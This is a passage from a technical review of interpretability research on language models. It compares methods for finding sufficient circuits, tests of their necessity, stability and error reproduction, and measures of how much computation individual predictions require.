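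However, they noticed that the edge scores from a rephrased question sometimes gave a good circuit for the original. Their *best-of-N* method uses another language model to write nine paraphrases, then scores the edges on the original and on each paraphrase. It builds a circuit of the same size from each of the ten sets of scores, tests them all on the original question and keeps the best one. Averaging the scores to build a single circuit doesn't help.

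They also changed how they score a circuit, because normalised faithfulness $f$ is unstable for single questions. On one marketing question, restoring the question changed the model's preference between the options so little that a 5,000-edge circuit scored 2.15. Their replacement, *normalised deviation faithfulness*, counts overshooting as an error and can't fall below 0:

$$\mathrm{NDF} = 1 - \min\big(|1 - f|,\; 1\big)$$

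The circuit that scored 2.15 gets an NDF of 0.

With best-of-N, circuits of 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model, reached an average NDF of about 0.6 on MMLU. Scoring edges on the original question alone required 200,000 edges, or 52%, to do as well. The model and test were the same, so the poorer search made the circuit look 40 times larger than necessary. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, circuits of 5,000 edges, out of about 1.6 million, reached an NDF of 0.4, and the simpler method couldn't match that with 300,000 edges.

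Wu and Barez describe an NDF of 0.6 as recovering about 60% of the model's performance. That is generous, because random circuits already score between 0.1 and 0.2. The score compares the right option with the average of the wrong ones, so it doesn't measure how often the circuit would choose the same answer as the model. Picking the best of ten circuits also favours those that score well by chance, but chance can't explain most of the result, because the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until it had more than 50,000 edges. The method applies only to answers that are a single token, such as the letter of an option.

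### Tracing why each head attends where it does

Franco and colleagues use a method called ACC++ to trace a circuit for each prompt without a corrupted prompt. It starts with the components that directly affect the logit of interest. For each attention head among them, it identifies the earlier components that made the head attend from one token to another.

An attention head computes how much to attend to a token by comparing the vectors at two positions, using a weight matrix that splits into separate directions. ACC++ treats what each earlier component writes along each direction as a possible *signal*. It ranks the signals by their estimated effect on the head's attention to that token, then removes them, starting with the largest, until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit, and the method repeats the process for the attention heads that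 sent them.

On the Mary-and-John task, the circuits in Gemma-2 2B averaged 87 components and 215 edges, compared with 688 components and 7,086 edges for an earlier version of the method. On a task of predicting "he" or "she", Gemma-2 2B needed only eight components and seven edges. Franco and colleagues also used a language model to describe the signals from the Mary-and-John task. The descriptions worked better than chance for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

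These circuit sizes don't show how much computation is enough to produce the token. The removal test checks whether a head would stop attending to a word, and Franco and colleagues don't run the circuit with everything else ablated to see whether it gives the same answer. The method also doesn't trace what caused a feed-forward layer to send a signal, so the circuits leave out some of the computation.

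### Eight components and thousands of edges

The table compares these counts with the token-wise edge counts of Kervadec and colleagues, for their example of a 32-layer model reading 100 tokens.

| Result | What it counts | Where it ablates or traces | Test | Search | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin, sufficient set | Neurons and attention channels | Last position only | Same top token | Repair and cut, knowing the answer | 8 of 46,080 (0.017%) |
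| Oskin, traced back | Neurons and attention channels | Last position only | 90% of net input at each step | Backward tracing | 736 of 46,080 (1.6%) |
| Wu and Barez | Edges between heads and feed-forward layers | All positions together | Average NDF of 0.6 | Best of ten circuits | 5,000 of 386,713 (1.3%) |
| Franco and colleagues, GPT-2 small | Components and signals | Chosen pairs of tokens | Head stops attending | Greedy removal for each head | 85 components, 154 edges |
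| Kervadec and colleagues, top token | Token-wise edges | All positions separately | Same top token | Ranking by vector size | About 5,000 of 5,022,103 (0.1%) |
| Kervadec and colleagues, more of the distribution | Token-wise edges | All positions separately | Top 40–60% of probability | Ranking by vector size | About 50,000 of 5,022,103 (1%) |

Three of the percentages are between 1% and 2%, but this is a coincidence, since each is a share of something different.

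The gap between eight components and 5,000 edges comes largely from which token positions the experiments ablate. Oskin's main model has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Using Kervadec and colleagues' counting method, it has 671,103 edges for a 100-token text. Of these, 656,667 (98%) lead to the first 99 positions, where Oskin removes nothing, so the search for eight components covers only the remaining 2%.

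Much of the remaining difference between the two results comes from their units. Most components in Oskin's sets are neurons, so a typical set of eight might have six neurons and two attention channels. Each neuron is a small part of one feed-forward edge. Each channel belongs to a head that can read from all 100 tokens, so it could involve up to 100 attention edges. With the 24 residual edges at the last position, the eight components would use up to 230 token-wise edges. If the 0.1% found by Kervadec and colleagues also holds for this model, their method would keep about 671 edges across all 100 positions. Counted in edges, the two results are then roughly the same size, although one sounds hundreds of times smaller.

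Oskin's search also uses the token to decide which components to delete, while the ranking by vector size does not. A search that used the token might well reduce the number of edges below 5,000, but it would still have to keep the computation at "keys", which Oskin's test uses without counting.

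## Testing whether a circuit is necessary, unique and stable

A sufficient circuit can make a prediction when the rest of the model is ablated. That doesn't show that the intact model relies on the circuit, or that another search would have found the same parts. Researchers can test both, and circuits with good faithfulness scores often fail these tests.

### Removing the circuit and keeping the rest

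The simplest way to test whether a circuit is necessary is to ablate it and run the rest of the model, its *complement*. If the complement still does the task, the circuit omits components that can do the task without it. Yu, Niu and colleagues ran this test on circuits found by earlier methods and report in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (2024) that the complements still performed adequately. They conclude that the earlier methods had missed essential components.

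Removing the whole circuit is the extreme case of Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which removes the same parts from the circuit and from the full model and compares how well each then performs. In this case the circuit is empty and the model keeps only the parts outside the circuit. If the circuit is complete, the two should do equally badly.

DiscoGP, the search method that Yu and colleagues propose, builds this test into its training. One term of its loss is lowest when the complement spreads its probability evenly over the $K$ possible answers:

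$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} = -\sum_i \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K}\,\log p_{\bar C}(y_k \mid x_i)$$

where $p_{\bar C}(y_k \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the complement gives answer $y_k$ on prompt $x_i$. Yu and colleagues report that removing a DiscoGP circuit reduces the model to near-random performance. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a search with this goal can reach it by including parts whose loss damages everything, such as an early feed-forward layer.

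They also ablate with zeros, arguing that substituting averages or values from other prompts leaves traces of the original information in the model. But zeros do extra damage, which can make a circuit look more necessary than it is when it is removed, and less sufficient than it is when it is run alone. This may partly explain their finding that well-known earlier circuits performed near chance when run alone.

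Gao and Gao ran a version of the complement test on their circuit for in-context learning, using the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B. With labels like "foo" and "bar", ablating the circuit's 189 heads at the answer position lowered the model's preference for the right label by 0.61 in log-probability, and ablating all 1,152 heads there lowered it by 0.60. The other 963 heads evidently can't support the right label there by themselves.

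A circuit can pass the test even if the model has a spare route. In the five-part example with two parallel routes, removing A, C and D stops the prediction. B1 and B2 still carry the plural signal, but their route also needs C and D.

### Comparing the circuit with random ones

Removing enough of any network will damage it. Li and Subramani therefore also remove a random set of parts from outside the circuit, with the same number of attention heads and the same number of feed-forward layers. They define necessity as

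$$\frac{\text{acc}(\text{random set removed}) - \text{acc}(\text{circuit removed})}{\text{acc}(\text{intact model})}$$

Suppose the intact model answers 90% of questions correctly, and its accuracy falls to 60% without the random set and to 20% without the circuit. Necessity is then (60 − 20)/90, or 0.44. The random set must have the same mix of heads and feed-forward layers as the circuit, because a set drawn from all the nodes would consist almost entirely of heads, and removing heads usually harms a model less than removing whole feed-forward layers.

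In five of the six tasks, removing the heads and layers that recurred across inputs did clearly more damage than removing the random set. In the sixth, a Boolean logic task, heads and layers also recurred across inputs, but removing them did little more damage than removing random ones, so recurrence alone doesn't show that a part matters.

Comparing a circuit with one for another task is a harder test than comparing it with a random set of parts. Li and Subramani found that removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy nearly as much as removing the task's own. When EAP-IG selected the heads and layers, removing the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more. With relevance patching, which passes credit for the output back one layer at a time, the difference was 5.4 points. Removing these circuits does more damage than removing random sets largely because the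 circuits contain parts that the model needs for many tasks.

Sufficiency tests also need random controls, partly to check that the test itself works. Gao and Gao first kept 67 heads and replaced the others with their averages over ordinary text. With rare words as labels, the model's preference for the right label fell from 1.13 to −0.79. A random set of heads gave −0.83, and keeping no heads gave −0.82. The low score didn't show that the circuit had failed, because the replacement values had pushed the model so far from its normal state that no set of heads could have passed.

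They then used values from prompts with the same pair of labels and added 12 heads found by further screening. The circuit now lost 0.47 of a preference of 1.14, while a random set lost 0.98. An earlier version of this control had instead made the circuit look better than it was. For labels like "foo" and "bar", it took replacement values from the same sentences with a different pair of labels, which helped the model towards the right answer. The circuit seemed to beat the full model by 0.49, but fell short by 0.28 when the values were properly matched.

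Comparing a circuit with a single random one is not enough to estimate how often random circuits would score as well. If a circuit is no better than random ones, it has a one in a hundred chance of scoring higher than 99 of them. Shi and colleagues formalised such checks in 2024. They developed statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit and whether the circuit is minimal, according to *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026).

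### When the remaining parts compensate

A removal test can also make a circuit look less important than it is, because the rest of the model partly compensates for the missing components. When Oskin removed the top 4, 16 or 64 contributors to a logit, the logit fell by only 42%, 50% or 47%, respectively, of the sum of their contributions.

Oskin attributes the shortfall to *self-repair*, in which the remaining components compute something different once their input has changed and so partly compensate for the removed ones. McGrath and colleagues, and Rushing and Nanda, had reported the effect earlier. The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small are another example.

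Some apparent repair is only rescaling. Removing components shrinks the final residual stream, so dividing the stream by its size inflates whatever is left. In the released GPT-2, removing a token's strongest supporters even raised its logit. Oskin therefore prefers to measure damage by the token's margin over its strongest competitor, because a shift shared by all the logits cancels out. In Oskin's own model, the two measures rarely differed on whether a removal had hurt the prediction, so rescaling is probably not the main cause of the shortfall there.

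A researcher can detect compensation by freezing later components at their normal values during the test. Gao and Gao did this for two heads that encode which class the new sentence belongs to. Giving these heads the values they have for a sentence of the other class lowered the model's preference for the original label by 0.53. The same change lowered it by 0.66 when the last six feed-forward layers were frozen, so those layers had been offsetting about a fifth of the effect.

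Freezing parts of the model also blocks any effect the circuit has through them. When Gao and Gao instead froze the queries of the later attention heads, which help determine which positions those heads attend to, only 0.04 of the 0.53 remained. A larger effect under freezing is evidence of compensation, but a smaller one may only mean that the circuit acts through the frozen parts.

### More than one sufficient set

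Oskin's search for a small set of components that produces one token normally starts from those whose removal changes the prediction. To test whether the result depended on this starting point, Oskin also ran the search from random components. The search then succeeded on 85% of predictions, compared with 89% from the usual start, and the median set had six components either way.

The two searches often found different sets. Researchers measure the overlap with the *Jaccard index*, the number of parts that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either:

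$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two sets of six that share three members have nine distinct members between them, so their index is 3/9, or 0.33. Oskin's pairs had an index of 0.31, far above the 0.0004 for random sets of the same sizes. About half the pairs shared at least half their members, but a fifth shared none.

If two sets with no members in common can each produce "are", neither can be *the* set of components behind the prediction. Oskin takes this as evidence that the model contains several sets that can each produce the answer alone. But each set passed its test with nearly everything else at the position zeroed, so the experiment doesn't show that the intact model uses both. A researcher could check by ablating each set separately in the intact model, then both together. If the prediction survives each separate ablation but not the joint one, the model has two routes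 to it.

The method of scoring the parts also affects which ones a search finds. Li and Subramani compared circuits of heads and feed-forward layers that EAP-IG and relevance patching selected for the same task. These circuits overlapped less, with an average Jaccard index of 0.23, than the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks, which averaged 0.56. Li and Subramani took the highest-scoring parts without first requiring each circuit to be sufficient, so some of the disagreement between methods may come from circuits that would fail a sufficiency test.

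### When no single head is necessary

Gao and Gao removed heads from the intact model one at a time, but this could not show that their circuit of 189 heads is minimal. Removing the most important head lowered the preference for the right label by only 0.14. Removing 20 of the reader heads together lowered it by 0.74, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers changed it by 0.02.

They explain this with a bound on how much one head can write. If the heads' direct contributions add up to a preference of $M$, and no head contributes more than $\beta$, the number of heads involved is at least

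$$n \ge \left\lceil \frac{M}{\beta} \right\rceil$$

In Qwen3-4B, no head directly contributed more than about 0.2 to the model's preference, so a preference of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. The model used many more than that. When the new sentence changed class, 14 heads accounted for half of the resulting change in the answer, and 46 were needed to account for 80%.

The bound covers only what each head writes directly to the logits, so it rules out a single head that writes the whole answer but not one that controls the other heads. Gao and Gao used the bound to predict that removing the seven largest direct contributors would lower the preference by 0.3 to 0.5, but it fell by 0.16, with a confidence interval that included zero.

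The readers aren't interchangeable either. Doubling the output of three readers raised the preference by 0.40 with rare words as labels. But when Gao and Gao removed the other 17, the preference fell by 0.89, and multiplying the output of the remaining three by four recovered only about half of that loss. Multiplying it by eight made things worse. Removing any one reader has almost no effect, but a few readers can't replace the whole group, apparently because each carries some information that the others lack.

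Removing heads one at a time can also hide the importance of a group. For the heads in layers 22 and 23 that Gao and Gao had not yet named, the effects of removing each head alone added up to a loss of 0.01, while removing them all together caused a loss of 0.36. Some heads lower the preference for the right label, so removing one of them alone raises that preference, but this benefit disappears when the heads it counteracts are removed too.

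The circuit of 189 heads may still be larger than necessary. Wang and colleagues accept a head as part of a minimal circuit if removing it matters once certain other heads are gone, and Gao and Gao didn't run that weaker test. They also added 110 of the heads because they mattered when the labels were meaningful words such as "animal" and "food", but many of these barely matter with arbitrary labels. The other 79 heads alone kept about 60% of the preference, so the smallest set that keeps all of it could have well under 189 heads.

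### Whether the same circuit turns up again

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes three ways a circuit can be unstable. The search may return a different circuit when it uses new prompts of the same kind, or when it uses reworded versions of the same prompts. A circuit that does well on average may still do badly on individual prompts.

To measure the first kind, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the circuits found on each. Some of the variation came from EAP-IG's plain average of the gradients, which treats the activation as changing evenly between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how much the activation changes at that step:

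$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a_K-a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k)$$

Here $a_k$ is the activation after $k$ of the $K$ steps and $g_k$ is the gradient at that point. Suppose there are two steps. The activation stays at 0 in the first, when the gradient is 4, and rises to 1 in the second, when the gradient is 0. The change has no effect on the output, and CEAP gives it a score of 0, but EAP-IG gives it a score of 2. Across four models and three tasks, the circuits CEAP found with different sets of prompts overlapped at least as much as those EAP-IG found, and often more. They were also no less faithful. At least part of this instability is therefore measurement error.

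Rewording the prompts is a harder problem, because it can change the circuit. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. They doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase the task in countless ways.

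In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, the complexity or the subject matter, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. They counted a circuit from variant $i$ as failing to transfer to variant $j$ if it scored lower on $j$ than $j$'s own circuit by more than the sampling noise. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven.

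In one task, the model reads where several objects are and has to name the object in a given box. Qwen2.5-7B's circuit for questions about the first object mentioned had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Some failures were smaller, because any shortfall beyond the noise counted as a failure. When transfer works in only one direction, one circuit may simply contain the other.

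The overlap between circuits was a poor guide to whether they would transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for the seven pairs that didn't transfer at all. Researchers therefore have to test a circuit on another version of a task to find out whether it works there.

A circuit with high faithfulness can also combine separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic problems with the box task in equal parts and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They found a circuit with 5% of the edges that scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on arithmetic. Almost all the mixed circuit's edges were in at least one of these two circuits. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts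 by their edge scores before the search, then hypothesizing that each group uses a separate mechanism.

Wu and colleagues argue that extreme scores on single prompts are mostly harmless, because they tend to come from small denominators. Suppose making the subject singular shifts the model's preference for a singular verb by 0.02 in probability and the circuit's by 0.10. The circuit's shift is five times the model's, but the error is only 0.08. On another prompt, the shifts might be 0.80 and 0.60. The ratio of 0.75 is much closer to 1, but the error of 0.20 is larger. Reporting both the ratio and the error avoids this confusion. When the model is almost undecided, though, even a small error can reverse its choice.

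### Whether the circuit makes the model's mistakes

When a circuit gives the right answer and the full model gives a wrong one, the circuit doesn't explain what the model did. To test for this, Zhang and colleagues split prompts by whether the full model was right, then checked how often the circuit made the same choice as the model.

On the Mary-and-John task, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model 99.1% of the time but reproduce none of its errors. Zhang and colleagues found that four published circuits and search methods came closer to this pattern than one would expect from their faithfulness scores. The figures below use mean ablation.

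| Circuit | Size | Normalised faithfulness | Same choice when the model is right | Same choice when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built, from Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | about 260 edges | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The EAP-IG circuit has a fifth of the model's edges but still fails to reproduce most of the model's errors. The three automated searches tried to match the model's whole output distribution, including on prompts it gets wrong. But errors are rare in this task, so missing them has little effect on an average over prompts. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in an ACDC search, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

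A circuit can match many of the model's errors by chance, since a coin toss would match half of them when there are only two names to choose from. A circuit can also miss errors because the model's scores for the possible answers were nearly tied on those prompts, so Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close. On a set of science questions, a Llama-3.1-8B circuit with 2% of the edges matched 54.9% of errors and 80.0% of all correct answers, but only 46.7% of the close correct answers, so it did poorly on close calls in general. On the Mary-and-John task, the gap between errors and correct answers remained after this correction. In a task about Python documentation, however, an EAP-IG circuit reproduced slightly more of the errors than of the correct answers.

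Zhang and colleagues then searched for heads missing from the hand-built circuit. They restored 63 more heads, counting each head separately at each position, and tested the result on 26,000 new prompts. Agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Agreement on errors reached at most 41.3% with random additions of the same kind, and 20.4% with only an added bias towards the wrong name.

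The larger circuit reproduced 137 more errors, and some of them depended on a word that has nothing to do with who received the gift. In a prompt that mentioned a bone, for example, the researchers replaced what the added heads read from "bone" with what they would have read from "snack". This change restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. A circuit could leave out these heads and still explain how the model finds the right name, but explaining why the model failed would require them.

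### What a circuit claim can mean

One reply to many of these results is that the redundancy is in the model, so the method is not at fault. If a model has two routes to "are", a search that returns either one is correct, and even a better search would not find a unique answer. Oskin's alternative sets and the in-context learning circuit both support this view. In the in-context learning circuit, heads have to share the work because there is a limit to what one head can write.

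Redundancy in the model can't explain all the disagreement between circuits. CEAP made circuits more stable without changing the model, so some of the earlier variation came from errors in the scores. And even if the model is redundant, a circuit that gets the right answer where the model gets it wrong doesn't reproduce the model's behavior.

A sufficiency test shows only that a circuit can produce the output within a given error on the tested prompts, with a particular replacement for the missing parts. This gives an upper bound on how much computation the prediction needs. Researchers also need evidence from the intact model before they can claim that it uses the circuit. If they claim to have found the mechanism for a task, they need to test the circuit on other wordings and on prompts the model gets wrong.

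### A checklist for a sufficient circuit

1. Ablate the circuit and run the rest. If the rest does better than the empty circuit, the circuit is missing something that helps with the task.
2. Repeat the tests with many random circuits of the same size and mix of parts, and with circuits for other tasks. If random circuits do as well, the result is no evidence for the chosen parts. If other tasks' circuits do as well, the parts aren't specific to the task.
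3. If removing the circuit has little effect, freeze later components and try again. A larger effect means that the model was compensating.
4. Run the search from different starting points and with a second scoring method. If the results differ, present the circuit as one of several.
5. Remove parts in groups as well as singly before calling any of them unnecessary.
6. Test the circuit on new prompts, other templates and other versions of the task. If it fails, limit the claim to the prompts on which it works.
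7. Report agreement separately for prompts that the model gets right and wrong, and compare close calls with close calls. A circuit that misses the errors may explain how the model succeeds, but not why it fails.

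## Comparing how much computation different predictions take

Researchers who can estimate how much computation one prediction takes can also compare two predictions. For instance, they can test whether a model needs more of its network to continue "The keys to the cabinet" than to continue "Once upon a". The comparison can be right even when both estimates are too high, because a weak search or a harsh ablation may inflate them equally. It goes wrong when the method overestimates the computation for some kinds of prediction more than for others.

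### What goes with high density

Kervadec and colleagues compare inputs by their *computation density*. For each input, they extract subgraphs of increasing size, called *traces*, and plot each trace's error against its size. The density is the area under this curve. A low density means that a few edges reproduce the model's output. Both of their studies use fragments of Wikipedia articles. *Sparse or Dense?*, from January 2026, covers 13 models and fragments of about 20 words. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, from May, covers 10 models and fragments of about 40 words.

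The two studies rank edges differently and reach different conclusions about how sparse computation is overall, but they find similar patterns when comparing inputs. In both, density is positively correlated with the *entropy* of the output, $-\sum_v P(v)\log P(v)$, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The correlation ranged across models from 0.06 to 0.28 in January and from 0.04 to 0.37 (mean 0.22) in May. The May study also found lower density when the model's top token was a common word, with correlations between −0.45 and −0.22. Inputs that produce dense computation in one model tend to do so in others. The average correlation between two models was 0.48 in January and 0.52 in May, with individual pairs in May ranging from 0.26 to 0.71.

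Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one quantity that the other accounts for (for the May figures, variation in rank). Entropy, with a correlation of 0.22, therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in density. The frequency of the top token accounts for between 5% and 20%, depending on the model, and even another model's density for the same text accounts for only about 27%. If the data are roughly bell-shaped and we guess that the higher-entropy fragment of a random pair has the higher density, we will be right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Using another model's density instead would make us right about 68% of the time.

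Kervadec and colleagues take the agreement between models as evidence that density depends more on the text than on the details of a model. That is plausible, but fragment length could produce some of the agreement. A given number of edges is a smaller share of the graph for a longer fragment. Because all the models read the same fragments, this effect would raise or lower their densities together. Neither study reports the agreement for fragments of equal length.

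### Rare words and later words

In the January study, Kervadec and colleagues also measured density on text that the models wrote themselves. They had models of seven to eight billion parameters continue each of 660 openings from fiction, news and Wikipedia for 30 tokens. They measured density at every new token and gave each word the highest density among its tokens. They then trained a regression model, made of many small decision trees, to predict a word's density from its frequency in a large word list and its position in the text. To interpret the regression, they used SHAP values, which divide each of its predictions among the inputs.

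Rarer words had higher predicted density in every model. Position had a less consistent effect. Density fell as the text went on in three models and stayed fairly flat in the other two. In all five, density was higher for the first words after the opening. Kervadec and colleagues speculate that this is because the model had just read human writing, which is less typical for it than its own output. They don't report how accurately the regression predicts density, so the SHAP values show the direction of each effect but not how much of the variation the two properties explain.

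Two details of the method could produce part of these results. Rare words usually consist of several tokens, and a word's score is the highest value among its tokens, which tends to be higher than a single value. If density followed a bell curve and were unrelated to rarity, a three-token word would still score 0.85 standard deviations above the mean on average. Text length could also affect the results for position, as it could the agreement between models. In a 32-layer model with 32 heads per layer, the graph has about six times as many edges at 50 tokens as at 20, so a trace that contained the same number of edges would appear about one-sixth as large.

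Common words may also have an advantage at the smallest circuit sizes, because an almost empty circuit may favour them regardless of the text. Kervadec and colleagues infer from their May results that sparse traces encode shallow statistics such as word frequency, but they don't subtract this baseline preference.

### Harder to compute or harder to reproduce

The correlation with entropy suggests that a model uses more computation when it is uncertain. But the correlation could also arise because a spread-out distribution is harder to match under total variation distance, the score used to measure density.

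Suppose the model is predicting either "are" or "is", and a trace lowers the logit of "are" by 1 relative to "is". If the full model gives "are" a probability of 98%, the trace gives it about 95%, and the total variation distance is 0.03. If the full model gives each word 50%, the same logit error lowers "are" to 27%, and the distance is 0.23, about seven times larger. The curve for the 50% prediction would stay high for longer and its density would come out higher, even if both predictions needed exactly the same edges.

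The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If a very small trace outputs a nearly flat distribution, it will overlap more with an uncertain prediction than with a confident one. The two effects apply at different trace sizes, and the net result is hard to guess. Kervadec and colleagues observed that for uncertain predictions, the error falls slowly over a long stretch as edges are added, which fits either explanation.

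To test whether the score produces the correlation between density and entropy, a researcher could add random noise of a fixed size to the full model's logits for each input and record the total variation distance it causes. The researcher would then compare densities only among inputs that are equally sensitive to the noise. If the correlation disappeared, it came from the score; if it remained, uncertain predictions do draw on more of the graph. The random traces that Kervadec and colleagues already use as a baseline could provide a similar check, since their density should correlate with entropy less strongly than the density of the real traces does. The two studies report neither comparison.

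Oskin found a similar pattern without using total variation. More confident predictions need fewer components to reach 90% of the net push towards the predicted token. The bias in the example can't affect this count, so the count gives the idea some independent support. However, it includes only direct contributions at the last position, so a confident prediction might still depend on a lot of earlier computation. Oskin warns that researchers can't compare circuit sizes between papers unless they know how confident the predictions were. This applies to Oskin's own medians of 53 and eight components, which cover only fairly confident predictions.

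Uncertainty is also a poor measure of difficulty. A model that can add will be confident about the last digit of a long sum, although finding it takes several steps. It will be uncertain how to continue "My favourite colour is", even though there is little to work out. To test whether harder inputs take more computation, researchers need problems whose difficulty they know independently, and they have to compare predictions of similar uncertainty. Some measures that don't require a subgraph have been tested this way.

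### The layer at which a prediction settles

One simple measure is how many layers a model needs before its prediction stops changing much. This measure comes from work on *early exit*, which saves computation by stopping the forward pass at a middle layer when the prediction already looks final. Researchers read a prediction from a middle layer by applying the unembedding matrix to the residual stream there, as if that layer were the last.

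Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, use this to define *deep-thinking tokens*. If $h_{t,l}$ is the residual stream for token $t$ after layer $l$, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, then

$$p_{t,l} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_{t,l}), \qquad c_t = \min\{\,l : \mathrm{JSD}(p_{t,L}, p_{t,l}) \le g\,\}$$

where $L$ is the last layer. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of two distributions from the midpoint between them. The settling layer $c_t$ is the first one whose prediction comes within the threshold $g$ of the final one. A token counts as deep-thinking if it settles in roughly the last 15% of the layers, which in a model with 36 layers means layer 31 or later. In one worked answer, words like "and" and "is" settled early, while numbers after "+" or "=" settled late. The answer "13" settled earlier once it had already appeared in the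 text.

Chen and colleagues tested whether responses with a larger share of deep-thinking tokens are more often correct. They ran eight variants of reasoning models on four sets of difficult mathematics and science questions and sampled 25 responses to each question. For each of the 32 combinations of model and question set, they sorted the responses into five bins by their share of deep-thinking tokens and correlated the bins with their average accuracy. The mean correlation was 0.69, compared with −0.59 for response length and 0.61 for the best measure of confidence.

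The figure of 0.69 is weak evidence about single responses, because averaging within bins removes most of the variation between responses. A single correlation over five points must reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, although 30 of the 32 correlations were positive. The bins also appear to mix responses to different questions. If so, the high-accuracy bins may contain more of the easy questions, and the result would connect late settling with *easier* problems.

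A second experiment avoids that problem by comparing responses to the same question. Chen and colleagues sampled 48 responses, kept the half with the highest share of deep-thinking tokens in their first 50 tokens, and took a majority vote among those. This matched or beat a vote over all 48 while generating about half as many tokens. The result is evidence that the measure picks out better responses, but not that harder questions need more layers.

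The measure also depends on a threshold. On the science questions, lowering $g$ from 0.5 to 0.25 weakened the trend in the only model where Chen and colleagues tried it. And $c_t$ is the first layer where the prediction comes close to the final one, so a prediction that later moves away still counts as settled. A more basic problem is that the unembedding matrix may not decode the middle layers correctly. Oskin argues that the residual stream takes a form that corresponds to output tokens only in the last few layers. A model could have computed "are" by layer 15 without the measure counting the prediction as settled until layer 30. A late layer also doesn't imply a lot of computation, since a single attention head there might have changed the prediction.

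### How much new information the hidden state carries

Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025), in *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, measure computation by how unpredictable the model's internal states are. Prediction error can't measure it, because a random string of tokens is impossible to predict but gives the model nothing to compute.

They insert an extra layer partway through the model, which compresses each hidden state $h_t$ into a noisy code $z_t$. A small network, the *encoder*, gives the distribution $q$ of the code for that state. Another small network, the *prior*, gives a distribution $p$ for the same code based only on the codes at earlier positions. The *hidden-state prediction loss* is the divergence between them:

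$$L_{\mathrm{PHi}}(t) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})\big)$$

Training penalises this loss along with errors in the next token, which encourages the layer to pass on only what helps with later predictions. A random string produces a low loss because it gives the layer nothing useful to pass on. A text with a pattern that the model has to work out should produce a higher loss.

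To test this, Herrmann and colleagues needed text whose complexity they knew. They generated it from small random machines called *probabilistic finite automata*. Each machine has a set of states joined by arrows, and each arrow carries a token. Following the arrows at random produces a string. With $n$ states, $m$ arrows and $v$ tokens chosen from a vocabulary of $V$, describing the machine takes

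$$C = \log_2\binom{V}{v} + m\,(2\log_2 n + \log_2 v)$$

bits. For example, a machine with four states, eight arrows and four tokens from a vocabulary of 16 takes about 59 bits. The model sees several strings from a new machine and has to work out its structure to predict the rest.

A 12-layer transformer had a high hidden-state loss on this task, and a low one on random tokens and on sequences or machines it had memorised. Across 1,000 new machines, the loss correlated with the machine's complexity at 0.37 after controlling for next-token loss. The control matters because strings from complex machines are also less predictable. The density studies lack this kind of analysis.

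The evidence from a larger model is weaker. Herrmann and colleagues added the layer to a trained three-billion-parameter Llama model and ran it on worked solutions from MATH, a set of math problems graded from 1 (easy) to 5 (hard). After the same control, the correlation with difficulty was 0.079, which is confidently different from zero but accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

The measure is also awkward to use. A bottleneck in an early layer damaged the model's predictions, and the loss collapsed. Herrmann and colleagues therefore used layers 18 to 24, partly because the loss in those layers best distinguished texts they considered interesting from texts they considered boring. Choosing layers this way makes the distinction less impressive. The loss also rises when a random string appears twice, because the model has to carry the first copy forward to predict the second. Copying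 takes some computation, but it isn't the complex reasoning they hoped to detect.

### Comparing the model with a shallow shortcut

Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Token Divergence*, replace the bottleneck with something simpler. Some recent models come with an extra prediction head, often a single transformer layer, that guesses a token further ahead in order to speed up text generation. The researchers measure how far this head's guess is from the full model's prediction of the same token:

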